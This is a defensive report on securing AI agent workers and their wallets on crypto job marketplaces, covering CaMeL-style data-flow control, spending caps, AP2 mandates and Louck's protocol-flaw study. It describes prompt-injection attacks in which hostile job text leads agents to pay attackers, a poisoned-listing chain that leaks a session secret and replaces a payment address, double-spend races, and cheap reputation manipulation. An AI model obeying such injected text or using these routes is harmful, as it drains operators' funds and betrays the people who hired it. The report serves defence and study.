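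Approval is also expensive for small jobs. If a person paid $60 an hour spends five minutes checking the date parser job, the check costs $5, or an eighth of the payment. The job has to wait until someone is available, and on a market with instant start, another worker may take it first.

### Logs and a stop switch

Logs should record the job text, every tool call, each attempted network connection and every request to the signer. They belong on a machine the worker can't alter. A refused connection to an unknown server is a useful warning, because a legitimate date parser doesn't need to contact one.

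Attacks that use permitted actions are harder to spot in logs. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Isolation can also hide activity. Customers' security software couldn't see inside Cowork's virtual machine, so Anthropic provided event logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards, which is slower than live monitoring.

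A stop switch should cancel the job's credentials, shut down the sandbox and make the signer refuse further requests. Telling the model to stop is not enough, since a program it has already started may keep running. The operator can set the switch to trigger automatically, for example after several blocked connections. The switch can't reverse a completed transfer, and a false alarm may cost the worker its payment or, on Claw Earn, perhaps its stake.

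### How CaMeL controls the flow of data

The controls described so far limit where a worker can act. CaMeL, a 2025 Google DeepMind design, also tracks where each piece of information came from. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob a meeting reminder. Bob's address is in the user's last email.

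1. The planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that gets the email, finds Bob's address in it and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it under a name, without showing the contents to the planning model.
3. The interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks for Bob's address. The answer must have the form of an email address.
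4. The interpreter tags the answer with its source and with who may read it. Because the address came from an untrusted email, it counts as untrusted too.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the address is already on the user's trusted list, the message goes out. If not, the user has to approve it.

An attacker who wrote the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finished it without reading the email. The attacker can still get the quarantined model to return a false address. Willison's original two-model design would have sent the reminder to that address, but CaMeL's policy catches the false address in the last step.

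Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the usual rule for combining such tags. Anything made from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read all the ingredients may read the result. Suppose a patch combined the requester's code, which both sides may read, with the operator's private code. The permitted readers would be

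{operator, requester} ∩ {operator} = {operator}

and the software would refuse to deliver the patch to the requester. No model has to recognise the leak, but the software has to have tagged the private code correctly.

### What CaMeL achieves and what it loses

The original results came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as paying bills and managing email. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it was built to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

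CaMeL's developers also found ways to leak information around the tags. For example, an attacker may be able to make the program stop with an error only when a private value meets some condition, and then learn about the value by seeing whether the program stops. CaMeL doesn't try to prevent harm done by text alone, such as a misleading summary that a person believes.

The small loss of usefulness depended on the tasks. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan after it started. All 60 of their own tasks required this, and CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in their main comparison. No attacks succeeded either, but that result means little when the agent can't complete the tasks. Li and colleagues also told agents not to ask for confirmation, so the test excluded the human approvals that CaMeL can use. In *Evolution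 Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with two other models, and CaMeL again completed 0 of 60 tasks.

Later designs try to recover some of that flexibility or make the plan safer:

- Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole plan before it runs. A rule might say that no path through the program may send money to an untrusted recipient. If a path breaks the rule, the software shows it to the planning model, which tries again. This catches bad plans early, but doesn't help with tasks that nobody can plan in advance.
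- *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planning model write branches for everything it expects to meet on a screen. An attacker can't add a branch, but can fool the model that reads the screen into taking the wrong one, for example one that leads to a malicious website.
- Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built at Microsoft, may open untrusted data while planning. After that, its important actions need human approval, unless the user has first declared the data trustworthy. With the model o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks with no human approval, compared with 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every important action.

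Wang, Liu and colleagues gave up strict guarantees and had GPT-5 repeatedly rewrite the software around an agent, keeping versions that resisted attacks and still completed enough tasks. With GPT-4o mini, the chosen version cut the attack success rate on Li and colleagues' tasks from 50.4% to 3.0%. When not under attack, it completed 28 of 60 tasks, one more than the original. The search relied on results from the same benchmark, so new attacks may succeed more often than 3.0% of the time. The researchers also searched for attacks that would beat their best versions while leaving the user's task intact. They found 82, of which 43 worked on all four versions used for comparison.

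### When the stranger writes the plan

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues do too, and explicitly exclude malicious instructions in a trusted source such as the user's prompt. If a worker gave CaMeL the job text as its request, the planning model would turn the requester's demands into a program. An instruction to buy test data from a certain address would become a legitimate step, and the address would count as trusted, so CaMeL would not block the purchase, though it would still protect the plan from interference by anyone else.

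The operator can avoid this by writing the plan and treating the job text as data. For code repairs, the plan might be:

```
job   = fetch_job(job_number)
repo  = reader("repository address", job)
patch = repair_in_sandbox(job, repo)
submit(job_number, patch)
```

Everything from the second line on depends on the requester, so all of it is untrusted. The requester can affect what goes into the patch, but can't add a fifth line that makes a payment. The tags would let the patch go to the requester as long as it contained none of the operator's private data.

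The repair in the third line is the hard part because it is open-ended. The agent has to read errors and decide what to try next, which is the kind of work CaMeL couldn't do in the later tests. The operator therefore needs an ordinary agent inside the sandbox. An attacker can mislead that agent, but the fixed plan protects everything outside the sandbox.

Asking the operator to declare the job text trustworthy, as Prudentia allows, would be risky here. Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a ten-item to-do list, where one declaration replaces ten approvals. If an attacker wrote the list, an operator who mistakenly declares it trustworthy approves all ten items at once.

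### The example worker, rebuilt

When the date parser job appears, the reader fills in its form, and ordinary software checks the price, deadline and job type. The software creates a virtual machine with an empty memory, a copy of the repository and access to the package service. The coding agent works in that machine to repair the parser and run the tests. A proxy outside the machine places the patch on one branch with a credential that expires that day. The signer then submits a reference to the patch and refuses any other request from that job. The software deletes the virtual machine and keeps the logs.

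Suppose the requester is hostile and misleads the coding agent completely.

| Target | What the attacker could still obtain | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The repair | A working parser for nothing, if the requester is also the evaluator | Nothing in the worker's design |
| Wallet | Whatever the signer's rules permit | The signer, and the payment limits behind it |
| Code hosting | A harmful change on one branch, under the operator's name | A credential for that branch that expires |
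| Private information | The worker's standing instructions, and anything left in the sandbox by mistake | Keeping secrets out of both |
| Model use and computing | One job's full allowance | A spending cap outside the model |
| Other computers | Unwanted traffic to the permitted addresses | The network allowlist |
| The operator's machine | Everything on it, if the code escapes the sandbox | A virtual machine, or a separate computer |

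The first loss is 40 USDC of unpaid work, compared with 540 USDC for the worker without controls. Suppose that the signer and sandbox hold, and that each job costs 4 USDC in model use and computing. If *h* is again the share of hostile jobs, and hostile requesters never pay, the worker breaks even when

40(1 − *h*) = 4

which gives *h* = 90%. The unprotected worker could tolerate at most 7.4% if every attack worked, even with no running costs.

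If building these controls takes $2,000 of engineering time and each honest job earns a margin of 36 USDC, the operator would need about 56 honest jobs to recover the cost. That is more jobs than Claw Earn's public listings showed in September.

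## How can losses from the wallet be capped?

If the signer can only submit finished work, a misled worker can't spend anything. But many workers need to spend money on stakes, paid services or subcontractors, and a misled model can request any kind of payment the operator permits. The operator can still cap total spending through the wallet, whatever reason the model gives for a payment.

### Where to keep the money

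The simplest control is to keep most of the money where the worker can't spend it. Earnings can go to a receiving address whose private key is on another machine. Anyone can pay into an address without its key, so the worker doesn't need the key to get paid.

ERC-8183 complicates this because the escrow pays the same address that submits the work. The operator can register a smart-contract account as the provider. The account's code can allow the worker's key only to submit work and allow only the operator's key to move money out.

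A worker that needs to make payments should have a separate wallet with a small working balance, say 50 USDC. If earnings arrive there too, software outside the worker can regularly transfer anything above that amount to storage. The worker must not be able to change the storage address. Automatic top-ups are risky because an attacker who repeatedly empties the wallet can take the stored money too.

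### Limits on payments

Circle, the company behind USDC, offers agent wallets with caps on each payment and on daily, weekly and monthly totals. If the operator sets no limit, the wallet can move up to 100 USDC a month. Circle checks each request and rejects any that exceeds a cap, so the limit doesn't depend on the model or on software the worker could alter. The caps cover only USDC and EURC, Circle's euro stablecoin, so it is safer not to keep other tokens in the wallet.

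Changing a limit requires a one-time code that Circle emails to the operator. Circle warns against giving an agent unrestricted access to that inbox, because anyone who can read the code can log in and change the spending policies. In its *Skill*, a set of instructions for agents, Circle tells them to wait for a human to enter the code. A misled worker could start a change and ask for the code with a plausible excuse, so operators should enter codes only for changes they started.

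The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase documents two wallets with different risks. Coinbase says that with the first, the owner sets caps per call and per session that the agent can't change, and the agent can pay only for services that use x402. The second, a command-line wallet described in Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, also has caps and keeps the private keys in Coinbase's infrastructure, but it lets the agent send USDC to any address that Coinbase's screening doesn't block. A misled worker could use the second wallet to pay an attacker directly, up to the cap. To receive money from the first, the attacker would need to run a paid x402 service, which isn't much of an obstacle.

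Cobo's *Spend limits* describes a wallet whose caps stay fixed once an agreement with the agent takes effect. A worker can't get a cap raised halfway through a job, but a legitimate job that exceeds the cap may need a new agreement.

Operators also need to know how limits combine. On Circle, if a general limit and a limit for one blockchain both apply, the stricter one counts. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, instead approves a payment if any active policy allows it. If an operator forgets to remove a generous temporary policy, it effectively overrides the stricter ones. *AESP* does require human authorisation for changes that widen an agent's permissions. It also counts pending payments towards its daily, weekly and monthly totals, so a worker cannot exceed a limit by sending several requests at once before any of them is added to the total.

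### Limits enforced on the blockchain

A smart-contract account can enforce spending limits itself. Halborn, a blockchain security company, recommends this because completed payments are usually irreversible. The limits apply even if an attacker controls the worker's machine, unless the attacker also has the owner's key.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends keeping firm limits, such as caps and approved recipients, as close to the wallet as possible. It leaves it to software outside the blockchain to judge whether a payment makes sense, because on-chain rules can be rigid, expensive and too public. For example, a contract can easily check that a payment is below 5 USDC, but it can't easily judge whether a date parser needs the test data being bought.

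An on-chain check also applies when the payment runs. A check before signing can go out of date, because an attacker may change a contract before the transaction runs. *Proof-Gated Signing* includes an attack in which a token charges no transfer fee during the check, and its owner then raises the fee to between 30% and 90%. The paper's guard adds conditions to the wallet contract, such as a minimum amount the recipient must receive, and the contract cancels the whole transaction if any condition fails.

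In 260 scripted scenarios, this guard prevented 93.6% of the harmful ones and let 97.5% of the harmless ones through, compared with 71.4% and 83.3% for a fixed allowlist. The same researcher designed the guard and the scenarios, so these rates don't predict how often it would stop real attackers. The on-chain checks added about 41,000 gas, Ethereum's unit of computing work, to a typical transaction. At $2,500 per ether, that costs between 10 cents and $3, depending on network fees, though execution is typically far cheaper on networks such as Base. The guard is most useful for workers that trade tokens or call unfamiliar contracts, and less so for those that only pay USDC to known addresses.

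### Recipients, session keys and allowances

An allowlist limits payments to addresses the operator has approved. If the operator approves only a storage address and one data supplier, a payment to anyone else fails, even for 1 USDC. The list is less useful when it includes a marketplace's escrow contract, since a misled worker can hire the attacker through it.

Circle has separate lists for recipients and contracts. The contract list applies to which contract the worker calls. If USDC's contract is on it, the worker can grant an allowance to any address unless a recipient rule prevents it. An operator who wants to control allowances therefore needs both lists.

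With a smart-contract account, the operator can issue a new session key for each job. The key for the date parser might allow payments of up to 10 USDC to one supplier and expire at the deadline. In contrast, a login session on Circle's agent wallet lasts 28 days, although Circle's spending policies apply throughout. Per-session limits are weaker if a worker can open new sessions, because each one may have a new budget.

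Expiry doesn't remove a token allowance. Circle counts an allowance at its full amount when the worker requests it, so an unlimited allowance for USDC would exceed any cap. But Circle doesn't cancel existing allowances, and whoever holds one can withdraw the money without going through Circle's checks. The operator should set old allowances to zero before adding a cap, permit new ones only for the exact amount due, and check after each job that no allowance remains.

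Some payments can wait for approval through a separate channel, such as the operator's phone. The wallet might pay 5 USDC to a known supplier automatically but hold a payment to anyone new. The worker must not control the phone, inbox or account used for approval.

### Signed mandates under AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) limits an agent's purchases through mandates, signed statements of what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. Google announced the protocol in September 2025, and working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, are continuing to develop it.

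AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to authorise a purchase. If a person is present, they see and approve the final purchase. Otherwise, they approve an "open" mandate that sets limits, and the agent later signs a "closed" mandate with its own key for a particular purchase within those limits.

Suppose the example worker needs a paid service for checking dates. Its operator could sign an open mandate that allows up to $5 per payment and $20 in total, names two suppliers and expires that evening. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines each of these limits. To check the total, the verifier adds the new payment *a* to the sum *S* of earlier payments under the same mandate and requires

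*a* + *S* ≤ 20

If the worker has already spent $17, a request for $4 fails.

The company that supplies the payment credential must check the mandate before releasing the credential. If there is a payment network, it must check the mandate too. A related mandate lets the seller check that the agent may buy the items. AP2 requires that ordinary code perform these checks, because a language model could be misled. Faulty checking code would defeat the limits, even if the operator wrote them carefully.

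A valid signature proves that the holder of a key authorised certain terms and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the purchase was sensible. If the job text persuades the worker that it needs a useless $5 service from one of the named suppliers, the worker signs a genuine mandate with its key and every check succeeds.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2's limits are meant to cap the loss when an agent makes a bad purchase. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which used prompt injection to attack a working AP2 prototype, notes that researchers had barely tested such attacks on payment systems protected by cryptography.

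The operator may also sign a mandate that an attacker has influenced. Under AP2, the agent drafts the open mandate and a separate, trusted screen shows it to the operator for approval. A misled worker could propose a high budget or name the attacker as a supplier, and an operator who approved the mandate without reading it would authorise those terms. It is safer to write the mandate before the worker reads any job text.

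A worker might also try to use one open mandate for several purchases at once. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* forbids this, but makes the part of the agent that runs on the language model responsible for preventing it, and an attacker can mislead that part. As one possible safeguard, it suggests that ordinary software check each closed mandate before it is signed with the agent's key. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates too, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The key and the checking software therefore belong in the signer, where the worker's shell can't reach them.

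### The most a capped wallet can lose

Let *B* be the working balance, *D* the daily limit, and *T* the number of days until the operator detects the attack and stops payments. If nobody adds money to the wallet in the meantime, direct transfers can take at most

min(*B*, *D* × *T*)

| Example wallet | *B* | *D* | *T* | Largest loss from direct transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 500 USDC | None | Any | 500 USDC |
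| Capped, detected within a day | 50 USDC | 20 USDC | 1 | 20 USDC |
| Capped, detected within three days | 50 USDC | 20 USDC | 3 | 50 USDC |

After three days, the daily limit would allow 60 USDC in spending, but the wallet contains only 50. Faster detection therefore saves up to 30 USDC. If detection normally takes a week, the daily limit gives no extra protection in this example, and only a smaller balance would reduce the largest loss.

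If a daily limit of 20 USDC resets at midnight, an attacker can take 20 USDC just before midnight and another 20 just after. A rolling limit prevents this by counting spending over the previous 24 hours. Circle has said that its caps apply over a rolling time window.

Even a modest cap greatly changes how many hostile jobs the worker can afford. Suppose again that a job costs 4 USDC to run, and that every hostile requester refuses to pay and also takes 20 USDC from the wallet. The worker breaks even when

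40(1 − *h*) = 4 + 20*h*

which gives *h* = 60%, compared with 7.4% for the unprotected worker. This understates what the worker can tolerate if it takes several hostile jobs a day, because they all share one daily limit.

An attacker with a large existing allowance can withdraw more than the wallet's daily limit. If the limit is 20 USDC but the operator refills the wallet to 50 USDC every day, the attacker can withdraw 50 USDC after each refill, or 500 USDC over ten days.

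If the worker's software enforces the daily limit, a thief who steals the wallet's ordinary private key can bypass the software and empty the wallet at once. If a contract enforces the limit, it still applies to a thief with a stolen session key. Signed messages that permit withdrawals are another gap. *Proof-Gated Signing* excludes them from its guarantee, so the signer has to refuse them or check them separately.

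Some wallets also compensate users for some losses. MetaMask's *Architecture* describes a guarantee that covers up to $10,000 a month in losses on transactions that pass the wallet's safety checks, subject to eligibility and terms. The operator would need to find out whether the guarantee covers a payment that the worker itself requested.

### Many small losses

Caps limit the loss for each wallet, but an attacker can collect from many. A payment of 3 USDC passes a 5 USDC limit per payment and a 20 USDC daily limit. If 1,000 workers each pay it once, they lose 3,000 USDC in total. Each operator still makes money on a 40 USDC job and may never investigate. The attacker doesn't need to post 1,000 jobs, because a web page like the one Zscaler found can request the payment from every agent that visits.

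If one operator runs all 1,000 workers, it bears the whole loss. With a daily limit of 20 USDC per worker, it could lose up to 20,000 USDC in a day. It therefore needs a cap on the total across all its wallets, as well as one on each.

Small losses can also add up in a single wallet. In one attack in *Proof-Gated Signing*, the agent made 20 to 30 token trades that each lost about 1.8%, which was within the limit for a single transaction. Without a guard, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800. A $5,000 limit on total losses per session stopped the attack at $4,530 to $4,760 in nine of the ten runs, and in the other the guard refused the first trade. The limit would reset if the attacker could continue into another session.

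To catch small thefts, an operator can require a job number and a purpose for every payment and regularly add up payments by recipient. A single fee of 3 USDC looks ordinary, but it becomes suspicious when the same new recipient appears in fifty unrelated jobs. An operator with one worker won't see that pattern in its own records.

### The cost to honest work

Stakes can use up a small daily limit. On a 40 USDC job, a new worker on Claw Earn must stake 12 USDC. With a daily limit of 20 USDC, it can start only one such job a day, even though it normally gets the stake back. Once the stake falls to 4 USDC, it can start five jobs a day, but then has nothing left for other purchases. A separate limit for stakes would help, as long as the wallet can check that the money goes to the real escrow contract.

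A worker that subcontracts has to spend more money and pay more recipients. With a $20 daily limit, a worker that splits a research bounty into $12 parts, as patrulo hoped agents would, can pay for only one part a day. The operator could raise the limit or approve each subcontract, but approvals take a lot of time for small jobs. AP2 doesn't solve this either, because its current version doesn't cover passing a mandate from one agent to another.

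Allowlists are awkward for paid APIs, which charge per request, because the worker may discover a useful service only during the job. One alternative is to deposit a small amount for a single service. Mao and colleagues describe the Machine Payments Protocol, which lets an agent open a payment channel backed by escrow and then pay for each use with signed vouchers. If the agent deposits 2 USDC and can't add more, it can't lose more than 2 USDC through that channel. But the wallet may check its caps only against the deposit, so the caps can't detect that the service is charging for useless requests.

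Overall budgets can interrupt honest work too. *Proof-Gated Signing* reports a test of 200 random harmless transactions in five sessions. The session budget blocked nine transactions across three sessions because ordinary trading costs had used it up. The guard also refused some large but legitimate trades.

An operator can reduce these costs by setting limits for each type of job. A code repair might have no spending budget, while a research job could spend up to a quarter of its price on approved data services. For the date parser, the operator could also ask the requester to supply any test data, and decline the job if the requester insists that the worker buy it.

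## What can the marketplace and its payment protocol secure?

An operator controls its own worker and wallet, but the marketplace and its payment protocol determine where job posts come from, how parties prove their identity and who can release the escrow. A flaw in either can divert the 40 USDC for the date parser even if nobody misleads a model.

### Flaws that need no misled model

Louck looked for such flaws in three systems. CoralOS is a server that coordinates agents and pays them through escrow on the Solana blockchain. Fetch.ai's uAgents is a framework whose agents find each other through a shared registry. The third is the reference code for AP2, which developers can use as a model for their own software. Louck counted 33 vulnerabilities: 11 in CoralOS, 8 in uAgents and 14 in AP2. One of the CoralOS vulnerabilities is a chain of three others, so there are 32 separate flaws.

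All of the flaws are structural, so they can be exploited whatever model the agent runs. The attacker does have to be in the right position, which may mean controlling a registry or service, reading server logs, or sending several requests at once. Louck traced the flaws to five structural root causes and added a sixth that is semantic.

| Root cause | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software accepts registry content without checking its origin | 3 | A fake registry redirects one agent's messages to another machine |
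| Software trusts a payment address or identity that nobody has verified | 3 | A server supplies its own payment address |
| Secrets travel where others can read them | 4 | A session secret appears in a web address and then in a log |
| Software checks a payment and records it in separate steps | 9 | Two requests spend the same payment token |
| Software doesn't check what a caller may do | 13 | Anyone who can reach a merchant's server can call its checkout tool |
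| Planted text misleads the model | Not counted separately | The false payment rule in Louck's 1,440 trials |

In the double-spending example, the software checks that a payment token is unused, makes the payment and only then marks the token as used, so two requests that arrive close together can both pass the check. When Louck reproduced this flaw, a single process never paid twice, but two processes did in 30% to 57% of trials, depending on the length of the gap, and in every trial when the requests were synchronised. The 100% success rate for this class therefore depends on perfect timing.

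ERC-8183 has a similar weak point. In the draft by Crapis and colleagues, the requester states the expected price when paying into escrow, and the payment fails if the price has changed. The reference code omits this check, so a worker could raise the price of the 40 USDC job just before the requester pays. The contract would then collect the higher amount if the requester's token allowance covered it. A requester can prevent this by granting an allowance of exactly 40 USDC.

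### From a poisoned listing to a replaced payment address

Louck's attack chain combines three CoralOS flaws. First, CoralOS accepts a listing from a fake marketplace without checking a signature. The listing is for a payment agent and has instructions planted in its description. Second, when CoralOS starts that agent, the agent's session secret appears in the server's logs, within 138 milliseconds in one test. Anyone who can read the logs can then act as the agent. Third, CoralOS hires outside agents from partner servers, and when a fake partner server returns the attacker's payment address, CoralOS names that address as the recipient of the escrow.

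Louck ran all three stages in one test and showed that an attacker can replace the address. The test did not demonstrate a theft, because Louck couldn't get enough test tokens to complete a transfer.

The chain may also depend on the model more than the word "structural" suggests. In *AIP-BENCH* (2026), Louck's public dataset of 16 of the flaws, the model follows the planted instruction to register a new tool, which exposes the secret. A model that ignored the instruction would stop that version of the chain. An attacker who can read the logs or run the partner server can exploit the other two flaws without misleading the model.

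If the requester's software hired the example worker through such a server, the escrow would name the attacker instead of the worker. The worker could repair the parser and never get paid. The worker's operator can prevent this by having software check, before work starts, that the funded job names the operator's address.

### What Louck tested, and what the vendors did

Louck demonstrated 11 of the 33 entries on running software: nine in CoralOS (including the chain), one in uAgents and one in AP2. A second flaw in uAgents follows from the one demonstrated there. Louck reproduced a third by running the faulty function, which creates one wallet key but saves a different one. After a restart, the agent can no longer access money sent to its first address, even without an attack.

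The evidence for the remaining 20 comes from reading code, which can show that a bug exists but not that any live payment service contains it. This limitation matters most for AP2, where Louck examined only reference code. Of the 14 AP2 flaws, three appear only in the Python version, eight appear in both the Python and Go versions, and three are gaps in the specification. According to Louck, one of these gaps leaves limits on who may receive a payment unenforced. An operator whose mandate names two suppliers should therefore confirm that the payment company enforces the list.

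Louck notified all three vendors on 6 July 2026. By the end of that month, Google's reward programme for open-source flaws had declined the AP2 reports, and the other two vendors had not given a final response. CoralOS 1.4.0 fixes one of the 11 entries, a timing flaw in a budget check, but not the other ten. MITRE's *CVE-2026-30969* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, records an earlier session authentication flaw that CoralOS fixed in version 1.1.0. No later vendor response or fix for Louck's findings appears to be public.

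### A gateway in front of the platform

Louck also built PCAT, a gateway that runs five checks on web traffic between agents and commerce services without changing the platform's code.

| Check | What PCAT does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Registry responses | Blocks content without a valid signature | Registries have to sign their content, and a thief with the key can sign too |
| Caller identity | Checks that a payment address belongs to the party using it | Without an identity lookup service, it only records the request |
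| Communication channels | Blocks forged browser requests and unsafe redirects | It can only warn about secrets in web addresses |
| Payment state | Checks and deducts a payment in one step | Several copies of the gateway need a shared record |
| Tool permissions | Lets only approved callers use sensitive tools | It doesn't cover tools that run locally |

In Louck's tests, PCAT reduced the attack success rate to 0% for four of the five structural root causes. For the fifth, exposed secrets, it issued a warning, because the platform itself has to move the secret out of the web address. PCAT let through all 10,000 harmless requests, which puts its false-positive rate below about 0.04% for similar traffic. The slowest check took about 0.2 milliseconds.

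The 0% result applies only to flaws in traffic that passes through PCAT, and 14 of the 33 flaws are elsewhere. Those 14 include a certificate check that AP2's code skips when a file is missing, and wallet keys that uAgents stores unencrypted. *AIP-BENCH* marks the certificate flaw as one that PCAT blocks, which contradicts the paper. Louck wrote the attacks, the defence and the harmless traffic. He recommends an independent review before anyone deploys PCAT.

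PCAT doesn't cover semantic attacks. A valid signature on a job post shows that the post came from the marketplace and that nobody altered it on the way. A hostile requester's post would also carry a valid signature, even if its acceptance criteria asked for the worker's passwords.

### Are protocol flaws more important than misled models?

Louck argues that protocol flaws are the more consequential risk, because they work against every model and better training can't remove them. But the comparison also has to include how easily an attacker gets into position. Let *a* be the chance that an attacker can reach the position a structural attack needs, and let *s* be the success rate of a malicious job post, which anyone can write. If the structural attack always works from that position, persuading the model is the more likely route when

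*s* > *a*

If the job post works 0.2% of the time (*s* = 0.2%), which is close to the best recent results, the structural attack is more likely to work than the job post when more than one attacker in 500 can reach the position it requires. If the job post works half the time, more than half of the attackers would have to be able to reach that position. The share who can, *a*, varies greatly from flaw to flaw, since taking over a registry's domain name is difficult but calling a checkout tool that requires no login takes only network access.

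Writing a malicious description is easy. *Poisoned Mandates*, a poster by Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera for the DEF CON 34 hacking conference, follows text in a single product-description field all the way through AP2's reference code. The five attacks they built required only a registered merchant account and an ordinary storefront. A requester on a job market has similar access. *Whispers of Wealth* also found AP2 vulnerable to prompt injection despite its signed mandates.

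A developer can fix a missing permission check once and protect everyone who installs the update, but prompt injection has no comparable patch. An unpatched registry, however, can expose every worker that uses it, including those with careful operators and resistant models.

The Bankr theft involved both a chatbot that produced the attacker's command and a payment service that accepted a public post as authorization. Mao and colleagues conclude that agent payment security spans multiple layers, and that none of the protocols they compared covers them all. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) similarly identifies weaknesses in how standard payment and wallet interfaces fit together.

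Hostile job text is probably a likelier danger to the example worker than the protocol flaws, since every requester can write it. The protocol flaws are still worth fixing, because most have known remedies and the effort these take doesn't grow with the number of jobs.

### Screening job posts

A marketplace can screen a post before any worker reads it. It can also compare posts across accounts, which a single operator can't do. The best available test comes from RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents and people hire human workers. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar collected the 303 bounties publicly visible there on 20 February 2026. They labelled each one independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The abuses they found included mass account creation, impersonation in job interviews and requests for help with one-time login codes.

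They then wrote seven simple rules. One matched words about creating accounts, and another matched contact details outside the platform. The rule that flagged the most bounties, 35, matched low-paid ones open to many workers. Together the rules flagged 52 bounties, of which 51 were abusive and one was harmless.

This result is probably too optimistic. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the 303 bounties and then tested the rules on those same bounties, so nobody knows how well they would work on new posts. The study's counts are also inconsistent, since its six categories of abuse add up to about 35 bounties, not 51. Because the workers were people, none of the rules checked for prompt injection.

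The posters had no reason to hide, because the site apparently didn't moderate posts at the time. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a more careful poster could rephrase a request, keep messages on the platform or split one large bounty into several small ones. A poster could also keep rewording a blocked post until the market accepted it. A hostile version of the date parser job might not need suspicious wording, because the harmful part could be in the test code or on a page that the requester changes after the screening.

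Limits on posting speed would slow this trial and error. The busiest automated account on RentAHuman posted 20 bounties, with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. A market could also require human approval for unusual jobs, as Mehta and Deshkumar suggest, though reviewers would face the same fatigue as operators.

### Structured fields in place of free text

A market can have less text to screen if it replaces parts of the job description with fixed fields. The example job could have fields for the repository address, programming language, deadline and required date formats. Ordinary software could check that the deadline is a date and that the formats come from a known list. Workers could then choose among jobs without giving their models any of the requester's sentences.

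Fixed fields don't make their contents safe, because a correctly formatted repository address can still lead to malicious code. Most jobs also need some free text, such as an explanation of which dates fail and why. In *Poisoned Mandates*, one free-text field was enough for the attacks to work, even though the protocol used signed mandates and separate roles.

### Deposits and identity checks

A requester who could lose a deposit would have more reason not to post a hostile job. None of the markets described earlier appears to require one, although Claw Earn takes stakes from workers. Let *V* be the amount an attacker can take, *s* the chance that the attack works, *q* the chance that the market proves it, and *D* the deposit. Ignoring the value of free work, an attack has a negative expected return when

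*qD* > *sV*

Suppose the market proves one attack in ten.

| Worker | *V* | *s* | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 500 USDC | 50% | More than 2,500 USDC |
| Capped wallet | 20 USDC | 50% | More than 100 USDC |
| Capped wallet and resistant model | 20 USDC | 0.2% | More than 0.40 USDC |

Few honest requesters would deposit 2,500 USDC to post a 40 USDC job, so deposits are practical mainly where operators have already limited the possible loss. The marketplace also has to decide who receives a forfeited deposit. If it goes to the worker, a dishonest worker has a reason to accuse an honest requester.

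Under ERC-8183, the escrowed payment can't also serve as this deposit, because nothing can block the refund after the job expires. A hook contract could hold the deposit separately. The draft's reference code lets the escrow contract's operator limit hooks to an approved list, but a requester can always create a job without a hook. Unless the market changed the code to require the deposit hook, workers would have to decline jobs that lack it.

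Crapis and colleagues suggest that a hook could also check a requester's identity before accepting payment. This would make it harder for a banned requester to return under a new wallet, but it would exclude some honest users and require someone to store requesters' personal details. Criminals can also use other people's identities. One RentAHuman bounty offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, and others paid people $3 to $5 to register with cryptocurrency exchanges and complete the identity checks. At those prices, an identity check might deter someone stealing 3 USDC at a time, but not someone after a valuable code-hosting token.

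### Why current reputation scores are weak evidence

For high-value jobs, Crapis and colleagues recommend reputation or staking to guard against a dishonest evaluator. They point to ERC-8004, a companion standard with public registries of agents' identities and of feedback about the agents. As *Tempting the Agent* notes, an agent's ability to attract jobs then affects how much money others entrust to it, so a false reputation can be valuable.

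*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004 records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator can rate the agent without proving that they ever dealt with it. The researchers flagged reviewers as probably coordinated if their wallets received their first funds from a common source.

| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
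|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of funds isn't proof of fraud, since one firm may legitimately fund many wallets. The low cost of changing a score is stronger evidence against relying on it. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single new rating of

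*v* = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

moves the average to *τ*. The standard allows enormous positive and negative values. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 prevents that attack, but it doesn't stop fake positive ratings. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 could raise its average to 90 with ten perfect ratings, which would cost about 2.7 cents on Base. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed only one perfect rating.

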